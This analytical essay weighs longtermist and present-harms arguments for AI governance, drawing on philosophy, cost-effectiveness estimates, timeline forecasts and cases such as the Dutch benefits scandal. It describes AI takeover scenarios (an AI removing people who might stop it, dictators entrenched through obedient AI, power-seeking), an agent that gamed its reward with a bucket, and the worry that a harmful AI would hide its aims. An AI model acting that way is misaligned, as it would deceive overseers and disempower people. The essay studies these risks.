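# The Longtermist Case for AI Governance and the Case from Present-Day AI Policy Problems

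## What "near-term", "long-term" and "longtermist" mean in AI policy

AI governance is the norms, laws, institutions and decisions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of improving them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists several tools of AI governance, including standards that a model must meet in tests, rules about the data, methods and staff used to make it, and control over computing hardware. The political scientist Allan Dafoe divided the term into a descriptive and a normative part, a division that *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) adopts. The descriptive part covers the policies, laws and institutions that actually shape AI, and the normative part is the hope that these lead to good decisions. Most disagreements about priorities start in the normative part, because "good" doesn't specify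 whom a decision should be good for.

Two terms from philosophy, longtermism and strong longtermism, come up constantly in those quarrels. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, note that appeals to think ahead about climate change or poverty usually concern the next few decades, perhaps a century, whereas a longtermist takes seriously the idea that effects thousands or millions of years away could decide what we ought to do now. Strong longtermism is the view that the long-run future is the most important consideration in our largest decisions. William MacAskill, replying to Scott Alexander's post *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), explained that longtermists consider protecting future generations *a* key moral priority of our time, while strong longtermists consider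 it *the* key one.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that a disaster does not meet this definition if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. They call any event that kills at least five billion people a global catastrophe. A war or a pandemic could therefore kill most people now alive without being an existential catastrophe.

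There are three main cases for working on AI governance. The longtermist case rests on the field's effects on future generations. Advanced AI might end human history or permanently set its course, and on this view most of the people with a stake in the outcome have not been born yet. The current-harms case holds that AI policy should first address harms that deployed systems cause now or will soon cause. Its supporters point to problems such as discriminatory software and intrusive surveillance, which already have identifiable victims. The cost-benefit case holds that preventing AI catastrophe is worth its cost even if only people alive today count. It relies on the method governments ordinarily use to weigh the cost of a safety measure against the deaths it averts.

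In 2020, Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that people could see value in investing in AI governance on either contemporary or long-term grounds. Much of the earlier debate had treated the two as rivals.

### Presentists and futurists

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) calls the two factions "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists want attention to go to AI that exists or soon will, while futurists want it to go to AI that might one day radically transform the world. Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, admits that this is a generalisation and that some experts hold both views.

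In Baum's account, the futurists came first. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, the field entered a subdued period, the "AI winter", and most researchers turned to narrow systems for particular jobs. Baum finds the first presentists among them. The argument intensified in the 2010s, when deep learning began to yield useful products and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought Good's concern to a wide readership. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, responded in *The New York Times* in 2016 that talk of an existential threat was a distraction from systems that already discriminated by race and sex. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

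Baum then asks why people end up on one side or the other, and the reasons show that not every futurist is a longtermist. Some futurists want to build a machine with general intelligence as an intellectual feat, and need not have any opinion about future generations. Others, the longtermists, start from ethics: if all lives count equally, then future lives count too, and there could be vastly more of them than there are lives today. They care about AI mainly because it might change the course of civilisation, and would sooner compare it with nuclear war or global warming than with faulty software.

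The presentists also differ in their motives. Many are scientists who avoid speculation because their profession rewards testable work and because, as one historian of the field wrote, they feared for their respectability. Others, like Crawford, are concerned about social injustice. Baum notes the irony that the principle that everyone counts equally, which condemns racial bias, also leads some futurists to focus on the far future instead of racial bias.

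Since 2018, another camp has joined the debate: accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares their manifesto-style documents with those of people who warn of extinction and critics who concentrate on what AI is already doing to society. An accelerationist who looks forward to superhuman machines is a futurist by Baum's definition but would oppose much of what other futurists ask governments to do, so we can infer little about someone's policy views from that label.

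Baum himself wanted to reconcile the two camps. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) went further and called the division a mistake. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas later proposed terms on which the camps might cooperate. Another response was to ask whether "near-term" and "long-term" had a clear meaning.

### Four dimensions inside two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected the definitions in circulation and found that they did not match, sometimes even within one document. A career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four things that the pair of labels had bundled together:

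- capabilities: whether the concern is with current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further off;
- certainty: whether people understand the problem well or are still speculating about it;
- extremity: whether to consider effects of every size or to give priority to the very large ones.

Each is a matter of degree. Three examples, each with a counterpart in Dafoe's essay, show how far the four can diverge. The first is a hiring tool that ranks applicants from one ethnic group below equally qualified applicants from another. The second is a government that uses AI to watch its citizens so closely that no opposition can form, which makes the regime very hard to remove. Writers on the subject call a situation this hard to reverse "lock-in". The third is loss of control over a superintelligent system, an AI with abilities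 vastly beyond any human's. The system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off.

On capabilities, the hiring tool is at the near end, because employers already use such software, and loss of control is at the far end. Surveillance covers much of the range. Dafoe lists it among the uses of AI in 2020 and also describes a limiting case in which AI makes robust, even global, totalitarianism possible. Watching a city square doesn't require superintelligence, but better systems make it cheaper to watch every square at once and read everyone's messages.

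The order changes when the examples are sorted by when their impacts occur. A rejected applicant loses the job this week. A dissident may also go to prison this week, but if the surveillance succeeds, people born decades later will live under the same regime. This is a long-term impact of a near-term capability, so it doesn't clearly fit either side of a two-way split. Prunkl and Whittlestone say that their own research is mostly in this area because others have neglected it. They also ask whether injustices from today's algorithms might have lasting consequences for inequality, in which case the hiring tool would have long-term impacts too. Loss of control would affect both the people alive at the time and what future, if any, came after them.

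Of the three examples, the hiring tool's effects are the most certain, because an auditor can feed it matched applications and count the results. The cameras and arrests in the surveillance example are facts, but the claim that they will keep a regime in power for generations is a forecast. Nobody has observed humanity losing control to a superintelligence, and Shulman and Thornley, who take that danger seriously, call the AI estimates the most speculative of the ones they use. A technology's effects are hard to predict early on, but waiting until they are clear often leaves it too late to change them. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes this problem as a case of the Collingridge dilemma. It recommends looking five to fifteen years ahead, where current trends still give some guidance and more can still be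 changed.

The ranking by extremity is the reverse. A biased hiring tool can seriously damage people's lives, and a single product sold to many firms can harm a great many people this way, but it does not threaten everyone. Surveillance of this kind affects a whole country and conceivably more than one. Loss of control could affect every person alive.

Certainty and extremity are therefore in tension, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this is a large part of why the two communities remain divided. They regard these two dimensions as motives for choosing a subject, whereas capabilities and impacts are about time. They sort the disagreements underlying these motives into normative and empirical ones. The normative ones include whether we owe more to people alive now than to people who will live later, and whether the worst-off should come first. Someone who thinks the worst-off should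 come first will probably work on the hiring tool whatever they think about certainty. The empirical ones include how fast AI will improve and whether anyone can do useful work today on systems that do not exist yet.

### The date of a risk and the reason for acting on it

The empirical question of when a problem will arrive should be kept separate from the moral question of whose welfare justifies acting on it, although "long-term" has been used to answer both.

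A 2016 exchange shows this confusion. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and concluded that it was not a threat worth attention now. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on an early date. Etzioni's evidence about timing did not undermine that argument, because Bostrom's concern with the far future gave him a reason to care even if the date was remote.

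People also make the opposite mistake, assuming that a longtermist reason for concern implies a distant event. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's argument for strong longtermism says that the line between near and far future can lie as much as a hundred years from now. That line applies to an event's effects, and the event itself could happen much sooner. If an AI system wiped out humanity next year, a strong longtermist would place nearly all of the loss beyond the line, in the centuries when people would otherwise have lived. A person who cared only about people alive today would count some eight billion deaths. Both would need to prevent the event by the same date, though for different reasons.

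Alexander made this point early, in a 2022 post addressed to the effective altruism movement (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good). The movement was presenting AI risk to outsiders as a longtermist cause, beginning with the moral worth of descendants in the year 30,000. Alexander thought this was an odd place to begin. He cited a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If those dates were right, he wrote, unaligned AI (AI whose aims do not match human intentions) "might kill you and everyone you know" if you were under about fifty. He said the same of pandemics and nuclear war, where the movement's typical project aimed to prevent a disaster in the next 10 to 30 years. In his reply, MacAskill defended the longtermist framing but agreed that the world should be doing far more about global catastrophes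 even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years.

The forecast dates have since moved much closer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI development. Its main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher". A company has reached it, roughly, when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

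The biggest influence on the forecasters was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with most of the gain due to AI itself. They calculated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Their simple extrapolations now put the milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their fuller model that fit METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

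These forecasts change. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one member's median for an earlier milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 after the METR estimate, and another report could presumably move it back. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a commentary on the update, puts the chance of the 2027 milestone a little below 50%.

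The same commentary stresses the question "time until what?" The answer could be a capable system in a laboratory, its effects on the physical world, or the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Lifland fears that this last point could come within 3 to 12 months. Alexander expects slower progress. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034, of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and even odds that the point of no return follows within ten years. Medians do not add up exactly, but these estimates suggest a date around the 2040s.

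Lifland thinks the decisive moment could fall within the American presidential term that ends in January 2029. Alexander would place it several terms later, but still soon enough that most people now alive could expect to see it. Usage has begun to reflect these timelines. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to assess "near-term risk from loss of control" of the most capable AI systems, applying the presentists' adjective to what had been the futurists' standard example.

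## The longtermist case for investing in AI governance

The longtermist case depends more on how many people will live after advanced AI arrives than on when it arrives. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) is the fullest statement of it. The argument is that future people count as much as people alive now, and that there may be an enormous number of them. It also holds that advanced AI could permanently determine their prospects, that work done today can change the outcome, and that hardly anyone is doing this work.

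Equal counting means that a harm matters just as much if it happens later. Economists often discount future welfare at an annual rate, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. At 1% a year, a life lived a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting, but economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists, 38% agreed with a rate of zero.

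Someone can accept that future people count equally and still doubt that extinction wrongs them, since people who are never born don't miss out on anything. Philosophers call such views "person-affecting". Greaves and MacAskill reply that several of the AI disasters they worry about, unlike extinction from an asteroid, would not prevent a huge future population from existing but would make it worse off. Most theories of population ethics approve of making a large future population better off, so the case for work on AI needs fewer controversial assumptions than the case for asteroid defence.

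Estimates of how many people will live after us vary by many orders of magnitude. If humanity lasts a million years on Earth, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives a century, there will be 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) future people. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, give 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end figure. A civilisation spread across the Milky Way might contain 10³⁶ people, and conscious digital minds would raise the number further. Greaves and MacAskill multiply each scenario by its probability, so even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10³² people to the expected total. Their main estimate of 10²⁴ is therefore low by their own method. They also repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

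The size of the future supports the longtermist argument only if some effects of what we do now last long enough to reach it. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that would last a very long time once the world entered them. Extinction is the obvious example. Rule by a superintelligence could be another, and they describe two routes to it. In a takeover, a system that has improved itself far beyond human ability gathers resources and removes the people who might stop it, because both steps help with almost any aim. In what they call entrenchment, no AI disobeys anyone. An authoritarian state gets superintelligence first and uses it to dominate the world, with AI police to prevent rebellions and an AI army that will not stage a coup. The leader then hands control to a system that shares the leader's goals, doesn't age and can copy itself.

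They say that work that could change the odds includes technical research on making AI do what people intend and policy work that gets countries and companies to cooperate. When they wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a key focus on these problems, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. They concede that their argument depends a lot on this neglect. If the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects, they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true.

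### What a hundred dollars buys

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Experts tend to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction between 1% and 10%. Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% over the coming century, a figure they think even a very cautious person should accept. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur.

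One per cent of 0.1% is 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000. A hundred dollars is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, so it buys one chance in a trillion of averting the catastrophe. Multiplying that by the number of future people gives the return.

| Expected future people | What the estimate allows for | Value of $100 spent on AI risk, in lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Some chance of wide space settlement or digital minds | 1 trillion |
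| 10¹⁸ | For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system | 1 million |
| 10¹⁴ | A million years on Earth and nothing more | 100 |

Even in the bottom row, AI safety spending is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets. The weakest input is the claim that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill don't derive this figure, and they acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Instead, they ask how pessimistic the inputs would have to be for bednets to come out ahead. With 10¹⁴ future people, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and $1 billion removing only 0.001% of that chance, $100 would do as much good as saving 0.001 lives. They consider that combination unreasonable but grant that the matter is contentious.

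These beliefs about AI do look extreme. But the calculation also assumes, less obviously, that the spending helps more than it harms, and that humanity will be safe for a very long time once it is past the danger from AI.

### What to spend it on

"Carefully targeted" leaves open what the targets are. Dafoe addressed that question in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), an essay written at the Future of Humanity Institute. His answer depends on what one expects advanced AI to look like, and he describes three perspectives.

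The superintelligence perspective focuses on preparing for a single superintelligent agent, or a few. A handful of groups are likely to build it, so funding should go to them and the people around them, to improve their safety expertise, culture and organisation. Governance has to prevent a race in which every developer cuts corners for fear of losing. It also has to settle who controls the finished system and who shares in its benefits, which Dafoe calls constitution design. Slowing a race would also give technical researchers more time.

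In the ecology perspective, many AI services, agents and companies, rather than a single agent, together outperform people at important tasks. Humans might lose their economic place to machines without a sudden takeover, as in the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. The general-purpose-technology perspective, which Dafoe thinks is closest to the views of most economists and policy analysts, treats AI like steam power or electricity. On this view, even mundane systems could change wages, policing and the military balance enough to raise existential risk indirectly.

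Under both of these perspectives, the danger could come from many more scenarios, often with nobody to blame. Dafoe compares AI to the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change without any one person's negligence or malice. He calls such dangers structural risks. Addressing them requires broader spending, on economists, security scholars and people who know how particular ministries work, as well as on AI laboratories. He wanted a diverse portfolio covering all three perspectives, and admitted that this makes choosing harder because a funder can no longer rule out most of social science at the start.

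Dafoe added that the more one expects AI to improve itself rapidly, and soon, the more sense it makes to narrow the focus again to the leading developers. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect something like this, so by his reasoning anyone who trusts them should move money towards governance work focused on superintelligence.

Dafoe prefers to think of AI governance research as the first of two stages. It builds assets for a later stage, when a general, a chief executive or a head of state makes an important decision. These assets include finished papers, advisers who understand the problem and have the standing to be heard, and trained younger researchers. Funders usually assume what Dafoe calls the product model, in which research is worth only what its answers are worth, as with work on a COVID-19 vaccine. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research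 comes from assets other than the research product.

Dafoe's example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the danger of an arms race, but no one planning then could have foreseen the bargaining of 1945 and 1946. It mattered more that people like the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer were available to help produce the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the most serious plan for control. Dafoe thinks even that plan suffered because the American negotiator Bernard Baruch advocated for it poorly. The example makes the 80% plausible but doesn't support that specific number, which is Dafoe's own judgement about a field he was building. The model also depends on having enough time. The benefits of training a junior researcher come over a decade, so if the important decisions are made in 2028, someone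 who enters the field this year may be too late to help.

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Luke Muehlhauser (2021), who led Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, describes three bottlenecks that had made the money hard to spend. By his estimate, there were only a few thousand committed longtermists in the world, and few had the right skills. Funders could have paid outsiders to do much of the work, but they didn't know which "intermediate goals" to fund. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, he found very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers existential risk. Research might have settled such questions, but it was hard to define projects that would help unless the researchers approached the questions as longtermists.

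So Open Philanthropy mostly funded research on which goals to pursue, work on the few goals it felt sure of, scholarships and professional networks, and training and advice for people who might later have influence. One of those goals was wider awareness of how hard it is to be confident that a complex AI system is safe. Muehlhauser advised individuals to build up credibility for an "AI crunch time", a period of years when officials in Washington, Beijing and a few other capitals, along with companies with very large computing resources, would make the most important decisions. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

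Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work on technical governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis, and offered money for research, training programmes and general support. When the call closed, Coefficient Giving expected its giving in this area to keep growing through 2026, but it moved staff time towards finding critical gaps and filling them itself. It presumably now has firmer views on intermediate goals than Muehlhauser had in 2021. It also appointed its first managing director of public policy, Caleb Watney, whose job includes American AI policy.

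*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a newer fund with similar priorities. The fund's first priority is reducing global catastrophic risk, mainly through grants for technical safety and governance, with field-building and forecasting to support them. Its governance grants can address the period after AI matches human abilities in every domain. The fund expects most grants to achieve little and a few large successes to make up for the rest.

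Both funders describe their aim as reducing catastrophic risk, which someone who counted only people alive today could also support. Coefficient Giving's global health side, which it used to call near-termist, has also begun funding work on advanced AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call for $10–30 million of projects on how AI will affect health, jobs and policy in poorer countries. The upper figure roughly equals Open Philanthropy's total annual spending on AI risk when Greaves and MacAskill described the field as extremely neglected.

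### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts most of the longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument but disputes their arithmetic. He starts from a simple model in which each century of human existence has value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity receives the value of this century with probability 1 − r, the value of the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the whole future is v(1 − r)/r. That is 4v if the risk is 20% a century and 999v if it is 0.1%.

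Now suppose that some action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it, v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. The action is therefore worth (f × r) × (v/r), and r cancels:

value of the action = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk but protects a correspondingly shorter future. Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century, which is a great deal but far less than 10²⁴ lives. Thorstad directs this argument at people who believe both that humanity is in grave danger and that reducing the danger has astronomical value.

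This result affects the estimates in the table above. A future of a million years is 10,000 centuries, and under constant risk humanity can expect to last that long only if r is about 0.01%. If r is 20% instead, with ten billion lives a century, $100 spent on AI risk saves the equivalent of 0.05 lives, compared with 100 in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. That is still twice the return on bednets, but a factor of two means little when one of the inputs is a guess. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% rather than 0.1% gets 5 lives per $100, a very good return, and a fifth of that benefit falls within the present century. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that three common errors have inflated estimates of this kind.

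Assuming that the future gets better over time yields astronomical figures only if the risk per century is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries like the present one when the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 when it is 0.2%. Lowering the risk in every future century by a tenth doesn't help much either. Thorstad calculates that this would be worth five-ninths of one century if the risk is 20% per century.

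Longtermists usually reply that the risk won't stay constant. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself before learning to manage them, and will be much safer if it gets through. Thorstad models this with N dangerous centuries at risk r, followed by a lower risk for ever. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

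f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × (value of the safe future)

The first part can never exceed v, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. Suppose the risk is now 20% per century and an action removes a tenth of this century's risk. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, the action is worth 16 centuries. If the risk falls to 0.01% instead, the action is worth 160 centuries. But if the danger lasts twenty centuries before the risk falls to 0.1%, the action is worth 0.4 centuries. The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is close to zero.

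Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall sharply. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has shown how it would do so fast enough to cut risk many times over. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but the economic model behind this argument treats consumption as the source of risk, while the people most worried about risk attribute it to new technology. Colonies on Mars would protect against asteroids, but would do little against a superintelligence that had already taken control of Earth.

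These objections are fair, but Thorstad leaves the reason that matters most for AI governance to a footnote. AI itself might end the perils, for example by bringing civilisation under a single entity that can manage every other risk. If that could happen this century, N is very small and Thorstad's own formula gives large numbers. Nobody has evidence that it would happen. Such an entity also resembles the entrenchment that Greaves and MacAskill fear. Whether the outcome was good or catastrophic would depend on who controlled the entity and on what terms, which are questions of governance.

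Longtermists can also make their case without believing in the time of perils, as long as they don't rule it out. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will, or won't, survive for a billion years. This uncertainty favours the longtermist. If the risk this century is 20%, even a 1% credence that it will then drop permanently to 0.01% per century makes the action above worth about two centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the constant-risk model.

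### Effects that fade and effects that backfire

Saving humanity from one disaster does little for the year 100,000 if another disaster arrives before then. This problem is central to Tarsney's (2023) test of longtermism in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, worth about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing existential risk. The benefit of reducing existential risk lasts until some event cancels it, such as a later catastrophe or the rise of another civilisation that would have taken humanity's place. If such events arrive at a steady yearly rate, that rate works exactly like a discount rate.

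If humanity never leaves the solar system, the benefit is roughly p × v/r, where p is the change in the chance of surviving the next thousand years, v is the value of a year of civilisation and r is the yearly rate of cancelling events. Tarsney sets p deliberately low. He supposes that a thousand years of all humanity's labour would raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point, and gives the $1 million its proportional share, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. With that p, the existential-risk gift is better only if cancelling events happen less than once in about 80 million years. If humanity settles other stars, so that the value at stake grows with the cube of time, the gift is still better with cancelling events as frequent as once in 7,400 years.

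With a less cautious p of one in ten billion and a future civilisation worth a hundred times today's, the Earth-bound version favours existential-risk work as long as r stays below about 0.006 a year. That corresponds to a 45% chance of a cancelling event every century, higher than the 20% that Thorstad uses for his pessimists. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI implies a p of about one in a hundred million per $1 million, half a million times Tarsney's cautious figure, and gives the same 0.006 threshold even if civilisation's value doesn't grow. The longtermist case can therefore fail badly or succeed comfortably depending on how much a given sum reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

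Tarsney thinks the right response is to average over the uncertainty, which favours longtermism because the optimistic cases contain so much value. But the conclusion may then depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Philosophers call letting such probabilities govern decisions "fanaticism", and many people refuse to do it.

All of this assumes that the $1 million would do more good than harm. Critics who raise the problem of "cluelessness" doubt that we can know this. In its simplest form, the worry is that any act, even a shopping trip, changes who meets whom and so who is eventually born, with enormous consequences that nobody can foresee. Greaves and MacAskill answer that such effects cancel out in expectation, because we have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. Spending on AI safety, however, has an intended effect, and they think it is too pessimistic to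 insist that the spending is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

A harder version concerns possibilities we haven't thought of. A longtermist in the Middle Ages would probably have overlooked the value of science and might have worked to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a rational person can set aside some probability for unknown possibilities and still act on the best current assessment. A society that felt too ignorant to act could also fund research or save its money until it knew more.

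This is a good defence of acting under ignorance in general, but it is less reassuring about AI governance, where the specialists disagreed about which direction to push. Muehlhauser's colleagues could not settle whether slower progress makes the world safer, and the answer determines whether a large class of policies helps or harms. He also reported that several people, including himself, had tried for years to gain strategic clarity through research, without clearly getting much. This worry applies least to measures that are fairly clearly helpful, such as teaching people how hard it is to show that a system is safe. Dafoe's assets are also useful under this kind of uncertainty, because a capable adviser can change course when the facts come in, though an adviser can also give bad advice.

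### Whether AI would seek power

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, June 2026) turns to the probability of catastrophe. It examines the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument that companies will build powerful AI agents with aims their makers didn't intend, and that some of these agents will seek power until humanity has none left. Much of the support for this argument comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all pursue it.

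Thorstad objects that agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them. Money would help with many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he cares about other things too. For the argument to work, a wide range of agents would have to want power so badly that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

Thorstad finds the evidence for this thin. AI systems do pick up wrong goals. One agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But many of the standard examples involve very simple systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older language model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

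He then takes up a mathematical result by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. They considered an agent that moves between states with different rewards, and all the ways of shuffling those rewards among the states. Under most shuffles, the agent does best by keeping its options open. Being switched off closes every option, so under most shuffles the agent would avoid it. Thorstad proposes adding a "Dreamland" to the model, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there under most shuffles. So either the danger is easy to fix or counting options is a poor guide to behaviour. Counting possible reward schemes also doesn't show which one training will produce. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour some crime, but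 it isn't by luck that such a person avoids crime.

The criticism succeeds against the view that power-seeking follows almost logically from intelligence. Thorstad concludes that governments have given existential risk from AI more attention than the arguments so far justify, and that doubts about this risk weaken the case for longtermism as a whole.

That second step is harder to accept, because Greaves and MacAskill asked for a probability of only 0.1%. Showing that an argument fails to prove its conclusion doesn't bring the probability below that, and lowering it to 0.001% would require positive reasons to think that advanced systems will be safe. A chatbot's polite refusal is weak evidence of safety, because it shows only what a model writes when asked, and Thorstad himself mentions the concern that a system with harmful aims would have good reason to hide them.

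Thorstad's criticism also does not apply to entrenchment, since in that scenario a human seeks power using an AI that obeys them. Nor does it apply to most of the dangers that Dafoe sees from the ecology and general-purpose-technology perspectives. A longtermist who found Thorstad convincing would have reason to spend less on preventing AI systems from seizing power and more on governing who controls them.

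## The case for putting present-day AI harms first

Thorstad disputes how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much good it would do to prevent one. Most people who want AI policy to start with present-day harms make other arguments, which they could still make if the danger were large. These arguments don't depend on one another. Some people stress that governments can measure what deployed systems do and test remedies. Others appeal to justice, because the harm falls on particular people who are often already badly off. Many also think that talk of superintelligence lets companies and public agencies avoid responsibility for what they are doing now, and that policymakers should answer to living citizens.

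One can accept all four without dismissing the long term. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. They agree that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention, but they object to making superintelligence the centre of policy and to the calculations used to justify this.

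### Evidence

Researchers can measure how well an AI tool works once it is in use, which they can't yet do for superintelligence because it doesn't exist. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software looked accurate in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. Researchers can find such a failure by comparing the software's warnings with patients' records, and they can test any replacement the same way.

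The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is a larger example. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and from 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score. Officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* explained that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that officials got no explanation of why the model had picked a file. Parents suspected of fraud could lose the allowance and have to repay tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of a missing signature.

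By an early estimate, the authority wrongly pursued about 26,000 parents between 2005 and 2019, and the government has since recognised more. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000, or at least €780 million for 26,000 parents. The Dutch data protection regulator found that the authority still held dual-nationality records on 1.4 million people in 2018, and fined the authority €2.75 million. By then the authority had stopped using nationality in its risk model, and an outsider can verify this remedy by inspecting the model.

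The figure of 26,000 includes people whom no algorithm harmed. Some cases are older than the model, and others came from a team of human investigators who treated all the customers of a suspect childminding agency as suspects themselves. The repayments were ruinous because officials and courts read the law as requiring parents to return the whole allowance after a small error. Deleting the nationality input would have made the selection fairer, but it would not have helped a parent who had already received the bill. Still, investigators could separate the causes of the affair, and each involved something the government could change.

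Employment is a harder test of the evidence argument. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 13%, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. The article also reports that young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the rest, so nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

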